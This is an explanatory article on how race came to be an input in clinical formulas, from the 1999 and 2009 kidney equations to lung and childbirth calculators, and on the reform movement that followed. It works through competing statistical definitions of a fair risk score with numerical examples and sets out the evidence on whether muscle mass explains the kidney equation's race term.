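# Race as an input in clinical algorithms: how the tools were built, what they predict, and the dispute over fairness

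## How race came to be an input in medical formulas

Doctors use formulas to estimate things they cannot easily measure, such as how well the kidneys filter blood, and to predict events such as a heart attack. Many of these formulas, especially in the United States, use the patient's recorded race along with age, sex and test results. The race term, which is the part of the formula that changes the result according to recorded race, can be a multiplier, an added coefficient or a separate equation. A tool is race-aware if it has a race term and race-free if it takes no race input, even if its results still differ between groups. Since 2017, hospitals and medical societies have dropped the race term from several widely used tools and kept it in many others. Researchers still disagree about which of these decisions help patients.

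Take a man of 27 whose blood contains 1.2 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear, so laboratories use its level to calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the kidneys' filtering capacity in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. The NYC Health Department's *New York City Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA)* (2022) gives his eGFR as 93 if his record lists him as Black and 77 if it does not. The first figure counts as normal and the second as a mild loss of function. The whole difference comes from a multiplier of 1.21 in an equation from 1999. (The two figures fit the equation's original constant, 186. With the later constant, 175, they become 88 and 73, and he lands in the "mild loss" band either way.)

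The multiplier makes little difference for a healthy young man. It matters more near a treatment threshold, the score at which care changes. In the United States, a patient can start to accrue waiting time for a kidney transplant once eGFR falls to 20. Someone who scores 18 without the multiplier scores 21.8 with it, and can't start accruing time until their kidneys get worse.

### Three kinds of tool

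The kidney equation estimates a patient's current kidney filtration rate. Doctors can also measure filtration directly, though the procedure is cumbersome, so researchers can compare estimates with measurements in each group and see whose estimates are too high or too low. These comparisons provide evidence for the debate, though people may still disagree about which error is worse.

In lung testing, a spirometer measures the air a patient breathes out, and a reference equation gives the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The race term changes that expected value. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020), the paper that did most to start the present debate, put the usual American correction at 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients. The dispute is about whom to compare the patient with, so a more accurate spirometer would not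 settle it. If bad air or poor nutrition shrank the lungs of the "healthy" Black volunteers, a separate standard treats that damage as normal. But using a common standard would mean labeling healthy people as ill if the difference is harmless.

Most race-aware tools belong to neither of these kinds. They predict a future event, such as death after surgery, or a condition that only a further test can reveal, such as a urinary infection in a feverish baby. The outcome eventually becomes known, so researchers can check the predictions. A race term that raises a group's score can bring that group more care or less, depending on how the score is used. An older heart-risk calculator described in KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* gives Black patients a higher risk than others with the same risk factors, which leads to an earlier offer of cholesterol-lowering drugs. The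 cardiac surgeons' calculator also raises the risk for Black patients. In an example run by Vyas and colleagues, changing a low-risk patient's race from white to Black raised the estimated chance of dying in a bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586%. A higher estimate from this calculator may lead a surgeon to advise against operating.

### How a regression produces a race term

In *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) trace the oldest race term in medical formulas to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician who compared the lungs of enslaved Black and free white Americans and treated the difference as proof that Black people were fit for slavery. Most of the later race terms come from statistical regressions that researchers published between the late 1990s and 2018.

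A regression starts from patients whose outcomes the researchers already know. It finds the weights for inputs such as age, sex and test results that bring the formula's output as close as possible to those outcomes. Suppose that Black patients' true values are still higher, on average, than the formula's output. If the researchers add a yes/no variable for "Black", the regression closes the gap by setting the variable's coefficient to the size of the gap. *Race-Neutral Clinical Calculators* (Lutz, 2025) reports that the kidney equation was developed this way, from a study with 1,304 white and 197 Black participants. The researchers used a logarithmic scale, on which adding a coefficient of 0.19 multiplies the result by 1.21.

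To predict a yes-or-no outcome, a formula usually adds the weights into a total *w* and converts it into a probability, e^*w* / (1 + e^*w*). A 2007 calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean subtracted 0.671 from *w* for a Black woman and 0.680 for a Hispanic woman. A patient whose estimate would be 87.9% as a white woman would get 78.8% as a Black woman and 78.6% as a Hispanic woman.

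Nothing in this procedure identifies what the coefficient stands for. Write the outcome as

y = a + bx + cu + error,

where *x* is something the researchers measured and *u* something they did not. Suppose that among patients with the same *x*, one group has on average *d* more of *u*. A regression that contains *x* and race but lacks *u* will then give race a coefficient of *c* × *d*. An unmeasured factor with a weak effect and a large gap between the groups (2 × 3) yields the same 6 as one with a strong effect and a small gap (6 × 1). So does a recording error that inflates one group's outcomes by 6. A larger sample pins down the 6 more precisely and does nothing to divide it up.

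Social conditions are one candidate for *u*. Horsfall and colleagues cite a study of 48,170 participants in a US national health survey, in which Black people's 60% higher premature mortality disappeared after adjustment for income, food security, education and other social conditions. That is strong evidence about early death, which poverty can cause in many ways, but it applies less easily to a measurement such as blood creatinine.

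Race may also stand in for unmeasured biology. Certain variants of the APOL1 gene raise the risk of kidney disease, and some researchers have proposed testing donors for these variants instead of using race in the index that rates donated kidneys.

The coefficient can also reflect how the outcome data were produced. One widely used tool used past health spending to measure how ill patients were. The health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the tool gave Black patients scores that were too low. This is label bias, in which the recorded outcome mismeasures the one that matters, and does so more for some groups than for others. The tool had no race term, but if its developers had added one, its coefficient would have reflected the spending gap. Past treatment can affect a coefficient in a similar way. Whether a labour ends in a caesarean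 depends partly on when the obstetrician decides to operate, so the minus 0.671 may partly reflect the habits of the doctors who attended the women in the study.

Sometimes the coefficient for race reflects little more than the sample of patients used to build the formula. The STONE score, which estimates how likely a patient with flank pain is to have a kidney stone, adds 3 of a possible 13 points if the patient is not Black. When other researchers tested the score on new patients, race did not predict stones.

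Developers often knew that they could not explain the race terms in their formulas. The cardiac surgeons wrote of their own term that "we do not know the underlying mechanism", and named genetics, drug response, other diseases and poverty as possible explanations. Developers also did not have to include race just because it was correlated with the outcome. In the data behind the childbirth calculator, marriage and private insurance were also associated with successful vaginal birth, but its developers left both out.

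Vyas and colleagues accept that a race term might be justified if genetic differences caused the gap, but they consider this exceedingly unlikely because geneticists keep finding more variation within racial groups than between them. That finding supports their conclusion less strongly than they suggest, because even if most variation across the genome lies within groups, a single variant with a large effect can be much more common in one of them, as with APOL1. The finding is strong evidence against using race as a general proxy for biology, the assumption that made many race terms seem natural, so each term needs its own evidence.

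A formula can predict well without anyone knowing why, so an unexplained coefficient is not necessarily wrong. But the explanation affects how far the coefficient can be trusted outside the original data. A coefficient that reflects housing or hospital practice in the 1990s may not hold in another city or decade, whereas one that reflects a gene should, at least among people of similar descent.

### Recorded race and genetic ancestry

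The "race" in these formulas is an entry in a record. American researchers mostly use the federal government's five racial and two ethnic categories. Asking people to identify themselves is the preferred method, but Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) point out in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, that its accuracy depends on which answers the form offers. In the 1999 kidney study, researchers assigned participants a race without asking them. In ordinary health records, sometimes the patient fills in the field and sometimes the staff do, and Horsfall and colleagues describe errors and gaps as routine. Clinics therefore enter race as patients or staff recorded it into a formula that was fitted to race as researchers perceived it.

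In July 2025 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people and most dialysis patients, stopped collecting some of the race and ethnicity data it had used in its mortality ratings of dialysis centres. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations...* (2026), thousands of centres could now appear better or worse without any change in their care.

Genetic ancestry is descent that researchers infer from DNA. It varies continuously and does not match the racial categories on forms. The mutation behind sickle cell disease protects against malaria, so it is common in parts of Africa, the Middle East, the Mediterranean, Southeast Asia and Latin America, yet many doctors think of it as a marker of Black race. The APOL1 variants are common in some African populations and rare in others, and they also occur in some European, Pakistani and Latin American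 people.

About one in seven babies born in the United States is multiracial, and the tools have no common rule for classifying multiracial patients. Vyas and colleagues ask whether the kidney multiplier applies to a patient with a white mother and a Black father, and find no answer in the guidelines. An early version of a calculator for urinary infection in small children counted children as Black if they were "fully or partially" Black. The American version of FRAX, a fracture-risk tool, offered no estimate for multiracial or Native American patients. A Black woman from the Dominican Republic is also Hispanic, and if her doctor makes both deductions in the childbirth calculator, the estimate in the earlier example drops from 87.9% to about 65%.

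Some doctors let the patient decide whether to enter race. Nathan Chomilo, a paediatrician in Minneapolis, told The Hospitalist (2022) that he offers to leave the field blank. But a blank still places the patient in a racial category, because the kidney equation without its multiplier is the one used for everyone who is not Black, and the surgeons' calculator defaults to white.

### How the reform movement grew

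The dispute over race in medical practice began well before the dispute over its use in formulas. In 2003 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a debate on whether racial categories belong in medical practice, which concluded that it would be unwise to stop recording them. Two years later the US Food and Drug Administration approved a heart-failure drug specifically for Black patients.

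The campaign against race terms began largely among medical students and trainees who had learned the kidney multiplier in class and asked what justified it. Beth Israel, in Boston, was the first hospital to drop it, in early 2017. Melanie Hoenig, who teaches kidney medicine at Harvard and worked for the change, told Lutz that it took "a lot of meetings with a lot of people", and that having friends in the laboratory helped.

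Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones broadened a dispute about kidney equations to medicine in general. Their paper appeared online in June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic and weeks after the murder of George Floyd, two events that Horsfall and colleagues credit with drawing unprecedented scrutiny to race-aware tools. It listed thirteen such tools in eight specialties. Eleven make predictions, and the exceptions are the kidney and lung equations, which have since drawn much of the attention. The paper proposed that doctors ask whether robust evidence supports a race term, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities. Vyas and her colleagues wanted to keep race in descriptive statistics, where it exposes disparities, and out of tools that decide care unless it meets these criteria.

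The paper's argument is based on the formulas and includes no new patient data. Most of the harms it lists are ones a tool "may" or "could" cause. Three years later, Tipton and colleagues noted that few studies had compared patients' health outcomes under different versions of an algorithm.

Institutions began to act before the evidence was complete. In September 2020 Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race in clinical algorithms, and a House committee wrote to the specialty societies whose guidelines used race. A task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended an equation without the race multiplier in September 2021, and the obstetricians' college endorsed a race-free childbirth calculator that December. Eleven New York health systems and organisations joined a city coalition, each pledging to stop using at least one race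 term. The American and European lung societies made a similar change in 2023.

The same reviews also led to more cautious conclusions. According to Horsfall and colleagues, the federal agency concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race depend heavily on the clinical context. A panel of fourteen experts and stakeholders later published guidance that warns against removing race from a tool before checking how this affects accuracy and fairness in that particular use.

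### How many tools still use race

*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, a November 2026 brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. Lutz cites a study that identified 48 clinical calculators with race as a predictor. Developers had removed race from only seven, leaving 41. Similarly, *Race-based algorithms to guide care are difficult to change*, a notice from the American nurse leaders' association AONL, reports that University of Pittsburgh researchers found at least 40 algorithms that still adjust for race.

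The count of seven out of 48 understates the reform, because it gives an obscure calculator the same weight as the kidney equation, which laboratories run on vast numbers of routine blood samples. The seven include the kidney, lung and childbirth tools. The total of 48 is itself too low in one respect, because it covers only calculators. According to the Doris Duke Foundation's *Resources for Journalists*, the online database that the study's authors built also lists laboratory tests whose normal range differs by race, treatment recommendations and drug guidelines that depend on race, and devices that perform differently across groups.

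Hospitals and laboratories also have to adopt a revised formula. David Jones, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, told Lutz that he had expected persuasion to be the hard part, but then found that each of more than 6,000 American hospitals had to decide for itself. Some contract with outside laboratories that keep their own formulas. Older spirometers had a physical switch for setting the patient's race as Black or white. A Digital Medicine Society brief for the California Health Care Foundation describes a "long tail" of lesser-known race-aware tools in medical record software, laboratory ranges and departmental protocols. California's health systems have no consistent inventory of these tools, so many hospitals could not list the ones they use.

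## What a fair score could mean

A hospital that finds a race-aware tool in its software has to decide whether the tool is fair, but "fair" can mean at least five different properties of a score. Computer scientists have spent a decade defining these properties and proving which can hold at the same time. Medical societies have mostly worked without those results. In *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) searched seven documents in which societies reconsidered race in algorithms for the lungs, kidneys, heart, childbirth and fractures. None cited a paper from a fairness conference or a major machine-learning conference, and none used computer scientists' terms for fairness.

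Fairness researchers, in turn, rarely cite medical research. In 515 papers from the main fairness conference between 2022 and 2024, only 519 of 39,203 citations (1.3%) were to medical journals. The count left out general journals such as *Science*, so the share of citations to medical research is probably somewhat higher.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that the lack of attention to computer science wasted research effort, because some lung studies set out to measure conflicts that follow from arithmetic. A society can still think carefully about who gains and who loses without citing computer scientists.

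### Five standards

In the definitions of fairness, *S* is a patient's score, here an estimated risk of disease. *Y* is the outcome, 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. *G* is the patient's group (many papers use *A* instead). P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) is the share of patients with score *s* who have the disease.

Suppose a test for a hypothetical disease has two possible results. Patients who test positive get a score of 50%, and those who test negative get a score of 10%. The scores are accurate in both groups, so half of the high scorers and a tenth of the low scorers in each group have the disease. The hospital treats the high scorers.

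| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High scorers (50% risk), treated | 500 | 200 |
| Cases among them | 250 | 100 |
| Low scorers (10% risk), untreated | 500 | 800 |
| Cases among them | 50 | 80 |
| Cases in the whole group | 300 | 180 |
| Missed cases, as a share of all cases | 17% | 44% |
| False alarms, as a share of healthy patients | 36% | 12% |

The simplest standard is not using race. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this by its legal name, anti-classification, and write it as

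d(x) = d(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in race,

where x is everything the hospital knows about a patient and d(x) is its decision. In words, two patients with the same record apart from race get the same treatment. The invented tool passes, because it takes only the test result. Some writers would also ban proxies for race, but almost every useful predictor is correlated with race to some degree, so a strict ban would leave little to predict with.

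Equal score distribution, or independence, means that scores are statistically unrelated to group:

P(S = s | G = A) = P(S = s | G = B) for every score s.

The invented tool fails this standard because half of group A but only a fifth of group B get the high score. If the hospital instead treated 35% of each group, it would have to turn away 150 patients in group A whose risk is 50% and treat 150 in group B whose risk is 10%. That is hard to justify when one group really has more of the disease. The standard has a more natural use in lung testing, where race-specific equations meet it by design.

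Equal error rates, or separation, means that missed cases and false alarms are equally common in every group. If *t* is the treatment threshold, then

P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = A) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = B)

P(S > t | Y = 0, G = A) = P(S > t | Y = 0, G = B).

The first line compares people who have the disease, and the second compares people who don't. The invented tool fails both comparisons. A sick patient in group B is more than twice as likely to go untreated as a sick patient in group A, and a healthy patient in group A is three times as likely as one in group B to get unneeded treatment.

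Calibration within groups means that a score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and group g.

Sufficiency is a slightly weaker condition than calibration. It requires the outcome rate at each score to be the same in both groups, but that rate need not equal the score. A tool would still pass if, in both groups, 40% of the people scored at 50% had the outcome. The invented tool meets both conditions.

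The fifth standard is the best expected outcome for each patient. Let *r* be the patient's risk given everything the hospital knows, *b* the benefit of treatment to someone who has the disease, and *c* its cost to anyone who gets it, including side effects and lost time. Treatment brings an expected benefit of *rb*, so it is worthwhile when *rb* > *c*, or

r > c/b.

The ratio *c*/*b* is the treatment threshold. The longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, published by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues in 2023, uses the example of diabetes screening. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the blood test, doctors should test anyone whose risk is above 2%. If the benefit in the invented case is five times the cost, the threshold is 20%, and the hospital is right to treat every high scorer and no low scorer, regardless of group.

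So the same tool, with the same patients, meets three of the standards and fails two.

### Why the standards conflict

The conflict became famous through a dispute about criminal courts. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figures for one Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low-risk. The company replied, also correctly, that among people labelled high-risk, similar shares of each group went on to reoffend.

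Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this could happen with an identity that links four quantities. In medical terms they are:

- *p*, the prevalence or base rate: the share of the group that has the disease
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of cases the hospital misses
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of healthy patients it treats
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of treated patients who have the disease

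A group of *N* patients contains *pN* cases, of which the hospital treats (1 − FNR) × *pN*. For every case it treats, it also treats (1 − PPV)/PPV healthy people. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* healthy patients in the group gives their rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this is 0.30/0.70 × 0.50/0.50 × 0.833 = 0.357. For group B it is 0.18/0.82 × 0.50/0.50 × 0.556 = 0.122.

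If PPV is the same in both groups, the middle factor is the same. If the hospital also misses the same share of cases in each group, the last factor is the same too. Only p/(1 − p) then differs. It is 0.43 in group A and 0.22 in group B, so group A must have about twice the rate of false alarms. Chouldechova showed that when prevalence differs and PPV is equal, no tool can have equal rates of both kinds of error unless it produces no false alarms at all. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in PPV or the error rates was certain.

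Doctors know a version of this from ordinary diagnostic tests. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives the example of a test that detects 80% of cases and correctly gives a negative result to 80% of healthy people. In a group where 20% have the disease, half of the positive results are correct. In a group where 30% have it, about 63% are correct. For half of the positive results to be correct in both groups, the false positive rate in the second group would have to rise from 20% to about 39%.

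Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about whole scores, without fixing a threshold. Their three conditions are calibration within groups, an equal average score across groups for people with the disease, and an equal average score across groups for people without it. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, giving everyone a correct 0% or 100%. The invented tool meets the first condition and fails the other two. Its average score for people with the disease is 43% in group A and 32% in group B, and for people without it, 24% in group A and 15% in group B.

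When base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions, but it may not. The simplest score that does gives everyone the same number, which is of no use to a doctor. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly satisfy the three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The same limits apply to a doctor's own estimates, because the proof does not depend on a computer producing the scores.

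The two theorems are easy to confuse. Calibration guarantees equal PPV only when a score has two values, as in the invented example. With more values, PPV can differ because the high scorers in one group may be further above the threshold than those in the other. A calibrated score can therefore have equal error rates at one threshold even when outcome rates differ, and Paulus and Kent go too far when they write that this will "never" happen. Kleinberg and colleagues rule out only equal averages over the whole range of scores.

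Economists had done similar arithmetic earlier. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, credits Jeff Dominitz with what seems to be the first formal analysis, a 2003 study of police searches for drugs. If crime rates differ between races, the police cannot equalise search rates, the detention of innocent people and the capture of guilty people all at once. Manski draws a parallel with medicine, where two groups cannot have both equal treatment rates and equal health if the treatment works better in one of them.

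### What blindness costs

Neither theorem covers the first standard, which is that a tool should not use race. The invented tool could leave out race and stay calibrated because a positive test meant a 50% risk in both groups. Often, though, the same test result means a different risk in each group.

Suppose two equally large groups of patients have the same test result, but the risk is 12% in one group and 6% in the other. A model that doesn't use race gives everyone the average risk, 9%. At a treatment threshold of 10%, the hospital treats no one in either group.

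A threshold of 10% means that the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease is ten times the harm of treatment. If each group has 1,000 such patients, treating the higher-risk group would do 1,000 units of harm and 1,200 units of good, because 120 of them have the disease. Under the race-free model, this group goes untreated and loses the net gain of 200 units. The lower-risk group gets nothing in exchange, since its members were better off untreated anyway. With a threshold of 8%, the race-free model harms the lower-risk group instead, because the hospital treats everyone, including 1,000 people whose 6% risk does not justify it. With a threshold of 5% or 15%, both models lead to the same decisions.

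If the two-to-one ratio of risks also holds at other test results, a race-free score of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 13.3% in one group and 6.7% in the other. Although the hospital appears to apply a single threshold, in practice it requires one group to have twice the risk of the other before it offers treatment.

Manski states that the best achievable average outcome never falls when a doctor learns more about a patient. This is because the doctor can ignore useless information. But the result assumes that the doctor knows the correct risk for each kind of patient, and that treating one patient does not affect another. It also covers only health outcomes, so any harm from the use of race itself, such as lost trust, would have to be counted separately.

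The result also doesn't establish how large the gain is. Coots and colleagues point out in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that the patients whose treatment changes have risks near the threshold, where treating and not treating are almost equally good, so the benefit per patient is small unless care is rationed.

Sometimes the hospital can avoid the choice by measuring whatever race was standing in for. If a blood marker or the answer to a question about housing explains why one group's risk is 12% and the other's 6%, race adds nothing to the prediction once the model includes that information. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that developers can safely drop a protected trait that has no predictive power left. If developers drop race before they find the explanation, the drawback just described remains until they find it.

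### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The invented tool misses 44% of cases in Group B and 17% in Group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such gaps are poor evidence of unfairness, because error rates depend on the mix of risks in a group as well as on how the hospital treats each patient. Here the hospital treats every patient with a 50% risk and none with a 10% risk, in both groups. Group A has more patients with a 50% risk, so it has more false alarms and fewer missed cases.

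A group's false alarm rate depends on the mix of risk within it. Adding 1,000 people with no risk to group A would lower its rate from 36% to 15% without changing anyone's care, because 250 of 1,700 healthy patients would be treated, instead of 250 of 700.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone in the group, including people far from the threshold, while a double standard would show up at the threshold itself. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues estimated diabetes risk for American adults and applied the same 1.5% screening threshold to everyone. Among people without diabetes, 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans would get the test. They also proved that for almost every set of group risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient leaves false alarm rates unequal.

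Forcing the error rates to match can hurt both groups. In the invented example, where the benefit of treatment is five times its cost, the hospital's best way to equalise both error rates is a lottery that refuses treatment to about 122 of group A's high scorers and gives it to about 135 of group B's low scorers. Both groups would then have a missed-case rate of 37% and a false-alarm rate of 27%. The net benefit of treatment, counted in units of its cost, would fall from 750 to 568 in group A and from 300 to 232 in group B. To equalise missed cases alone, the hospital would have to treat 500 more of group B's low scorers, 450 of them healthy, to catch 50 cases.

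One reply from people who still want equal error rates is that a sick patient in group B has done nothing to deserve worse odds of treatment. Calibrated scores do little for the 80 patients in that group whose cases the hospital misses. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) appeals to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity to argue that when a score allocates care, the model should be about equally likely to identify people with similar medical needs.

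In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration concerns what a doctor should believe about a patient, whereas fairness usually concerns what the doctor should do. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In the invented example, the ratio is 250 to 50 in group A and 100 to 80 in group B, or five false alarms per missed case in group A and 1.25 in group B. If a missed case is much worse than a needless treatment, a larger share of group B's errors are the worse kind. Hellman treats such a gap as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in itself, and notes that better accuracy would reduce the problem.

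That last point seems to me the most useful one in the dispute, and acting on it does not require a lottery. Suppose a second test could pick out 100 of group B's 800 low scorers whose risk is 50%. The other 700 would contain 30 cases. If the hospital kept its 20% threshold, it would now miss 30 of 180 cases in group B, or 17%, the same as in group A. The false alarm rates would still differ, at 18% in group B and 36% in group A, as the identity requires. But 50 more sick people would get treatment, and the hospital would have known to look for them in group B because of the unequal miss rates.

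Calibration needs a check of this kind because a bad score can easily be calibrated. If the hospital stopped testing group B and gave all 1,000 members the group average of 18%, the score would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 20%, the hospital would treat none of them and miss all 180 cases. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their own income and credit history. The fifth standard rules out giving everyone the group average only if "everything the hospital knows" includes what it could easily have found out.

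The choice between standards also depends on what the score is for. Paulus and Kent distinguish decisions in which patient and doctor both want an accurate estimate from those in which every patient wants the same answer. An inflated estimate of diabetes risk doesn't help a patient if it leads to an unnecessary test. When organs or intensive care beds are scarce, every patient benefits from ranking higher, but moving one up moves another down. Paulus and Kent think fairness criteria matter mainly in the second setting. Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise accept that a single threshold may not be right when supply is limited, when the consequences of a decision differ between people, or when one decision affects others. But a single score can serve both purposes. The kidney estimate guides a patient's own treatment and also determines when that patient can start to accrue waiting time for a transplant.

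Researchers have not settled on one standard. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) focuses on calibration, while *Towards Fair Predictions* favors equal error rates. The auditing tool for clinical models described in *KAISEN* (2026) measures all the main criteria and leaves the hospital to decide which failures it can accept. The choice of standard can change how a reform is judged. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a race-free revision of a calculator for urinary infections in infants narrowed the racial gap in detected cases but did not significantly change the gap in expected outcomes.

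### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Equal error rates, calibration and the best expected outcome all depend on *Y*, and so far *Y* has been the truth. In practice it is an entry in a record, and label bias arises when such entries are further from the truth in some groups than in others. If *Y*\* is whether a patient really has the disease and *Y* is whether the record lists it, one form of label bias is

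P(Y = 1 | Y\* = 1, G = A) ≠ P(Y = 1 | Y\* = 1, G = B).

Doctors can record a larger share of the real cases in one group than in another. Paulus and Kent give the example of thyroid and breast cancer, which are recorded more often in affluent communities than in poorer ones with the same amount of disease, because affluent communities get more screening. A model that learns from those diagnoses would direct still more screening to the affluent, which would produce more diagnoses there and seem to confirm the model. The care-management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied made the same kind of error by using health spending as a measure of illness.

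Standard audits can miss the problem. Suppose doctors record every case in group A but only 30% of the cases in group B. For patients who test positive, a race-aware model trained on these records would estimate a 50% risk in group A and a 15% risk in group B. An auditor who compared the scores with the same records would find them perfectly calibrated. With a treatment threshold of 20%, the hospital would treat no one in group B, including the 180 people with the disease. To find the error, someone would have to measure the disease directly, for example by examining a random sample from each group regardless of what their records show.

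A race-free model would do better here. It would pool the 250 recorded cases among group A's high scorers with the 30 among group B's, and give all 700 high scorers a risk of 40%. That estimate is wrong, but it is above the threshold, so the hospital would treat the right people. The race-aware model did better in the example of the 12% and 6% risks because those figures were true rates of disease. Suppose instead that they were rates of diagnosis, and that doctors had overlooked half the cases in the second group, so that the true risk was 12% in both. With the 8% threshold, a hospital using the race-free model would rightly treat everyone. If it used the race-aware model, it would estimate the second group's risk at 6% and not treat the people whose illness doctors were already missing.

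## The kidney function equation

To measure a patient's glomerular filtration rate (GFR) directly, a clinician infuses a substance that the kidneys filter out, such as iothalamate, and takes timed blood or urine samples to see how fast it clears. The result is the measured GFR. The procedure is slow, costly and invasive (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, 2023), so doctors nearly always start from creatinine instead.

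Muscle produces creatinine at a fairly steady rate. In a stable patient, production and clearance by the kidneys balance, so that roughly

creatinine level = creatinine production ÷ filtration rate.

If creatinine production stays the same and filtration halves, the blood level doubles. But high production also raises the level, so a patient who is muscular or eats a lot of protein can appear to have weak kidneys. The antibiotic trimethoprim raises the level without affecting filtration, because it blocks a separate route by which the kidneys secrete creatinine. The equations include age and sex largely because older people and women tend to produce less creatinine. Race was added for a similar reason, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

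### The 1999 and 2009 equations

The MDRD equation is named after Modification of Diet in Renal Disease, a trial of low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control. Trial staff had measured GFR in 1,628 people with kidney disease. Researchers fitted a formula to 1,070 of them, choosing from sixteen candidate variables, and checked it on the other 558. Staff had assigned participants' race by skin colour, and the researchers counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other participants as white.

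The first version used six inputs, including blood urea and albumin, and had a race multiplier of 1.18. The simplified version dropped those two tests:

eGFR = 186 × Scr^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 [if female] × 1.212 [if Black]

Scr is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. The race multiplier probably grew because race now accounted for some of the variation in kidney function that urea and albumin had accounted for.

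This equation was imprecise for people with healthy or mildly impaired kidneys, since the trial had enrolled few of them. In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a replacement, fitted to 8,254 people from ten studies:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. One of the two brackets always equals 1. The estimate changes slowly with creatinine below κ and quickly above it.

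Ten years later, with data from several thousand more participants, the race term fell from 21% to 16%. The new data also had problems, because a large share of the Black participants, 1,807 people, came from a single trial of patients with high blood pressure. The trial excluded people with diabetes, and nearly half of its participants had incomes below $15,000 a year. Comparing Black and non-Black participants therefore partly meant comparing that trial with others.

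### Whether muscle explains the race term

The developers of the 1999 equation justified its race term by citing studies in which Black people had more muscle on average than white people. Mohottige and colleagues criticise those studies for relying on convenience samples and unvalidated measures of muscle.

Much better evidence came from *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which studied 1,248 American adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black. Each had a measured GFR, a DNA sample and a 24-hour urine collection, and nearly all had a bioimpedance test, which estimates lean body mass by passing a weak current through the body. At the same age, sex and measured GFR, Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine in their blood than the other participants. Because the same study recruited both groups, this is good evidence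 that the difference is real, at least among Americans with kidney disease.

Muscle mass explained little of the difference by race. An equation with creatinine, age, sex and race gave Black participants a GFR 12.8% higher than others of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. Adding lean mass lowered that figure to 12.4%, adding height instead lowered it to 12.0%, and adding urinary creatinine instead lowered it to 10.7%. The best combination of measures lowered it to 8.7%. Diet and kidney secretion didn't explain the difference either. Black participants reported eating less protein, which should lower creatinine, and their kidneys secreted creatinine at about the same rate as other participants' kidneys.

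Muscle may still matter more than these figures suggest. Bioimpedance and a single day's urine are rough measures, and a regression underestimates the effect of a roughly measured factor and attributes the rest to race. Black participants excreted about 11% more creatinine a day in their urine (1,470 against 1,325 milligrams), which is consistent with higher production, though nobody has shown why they would produce more.

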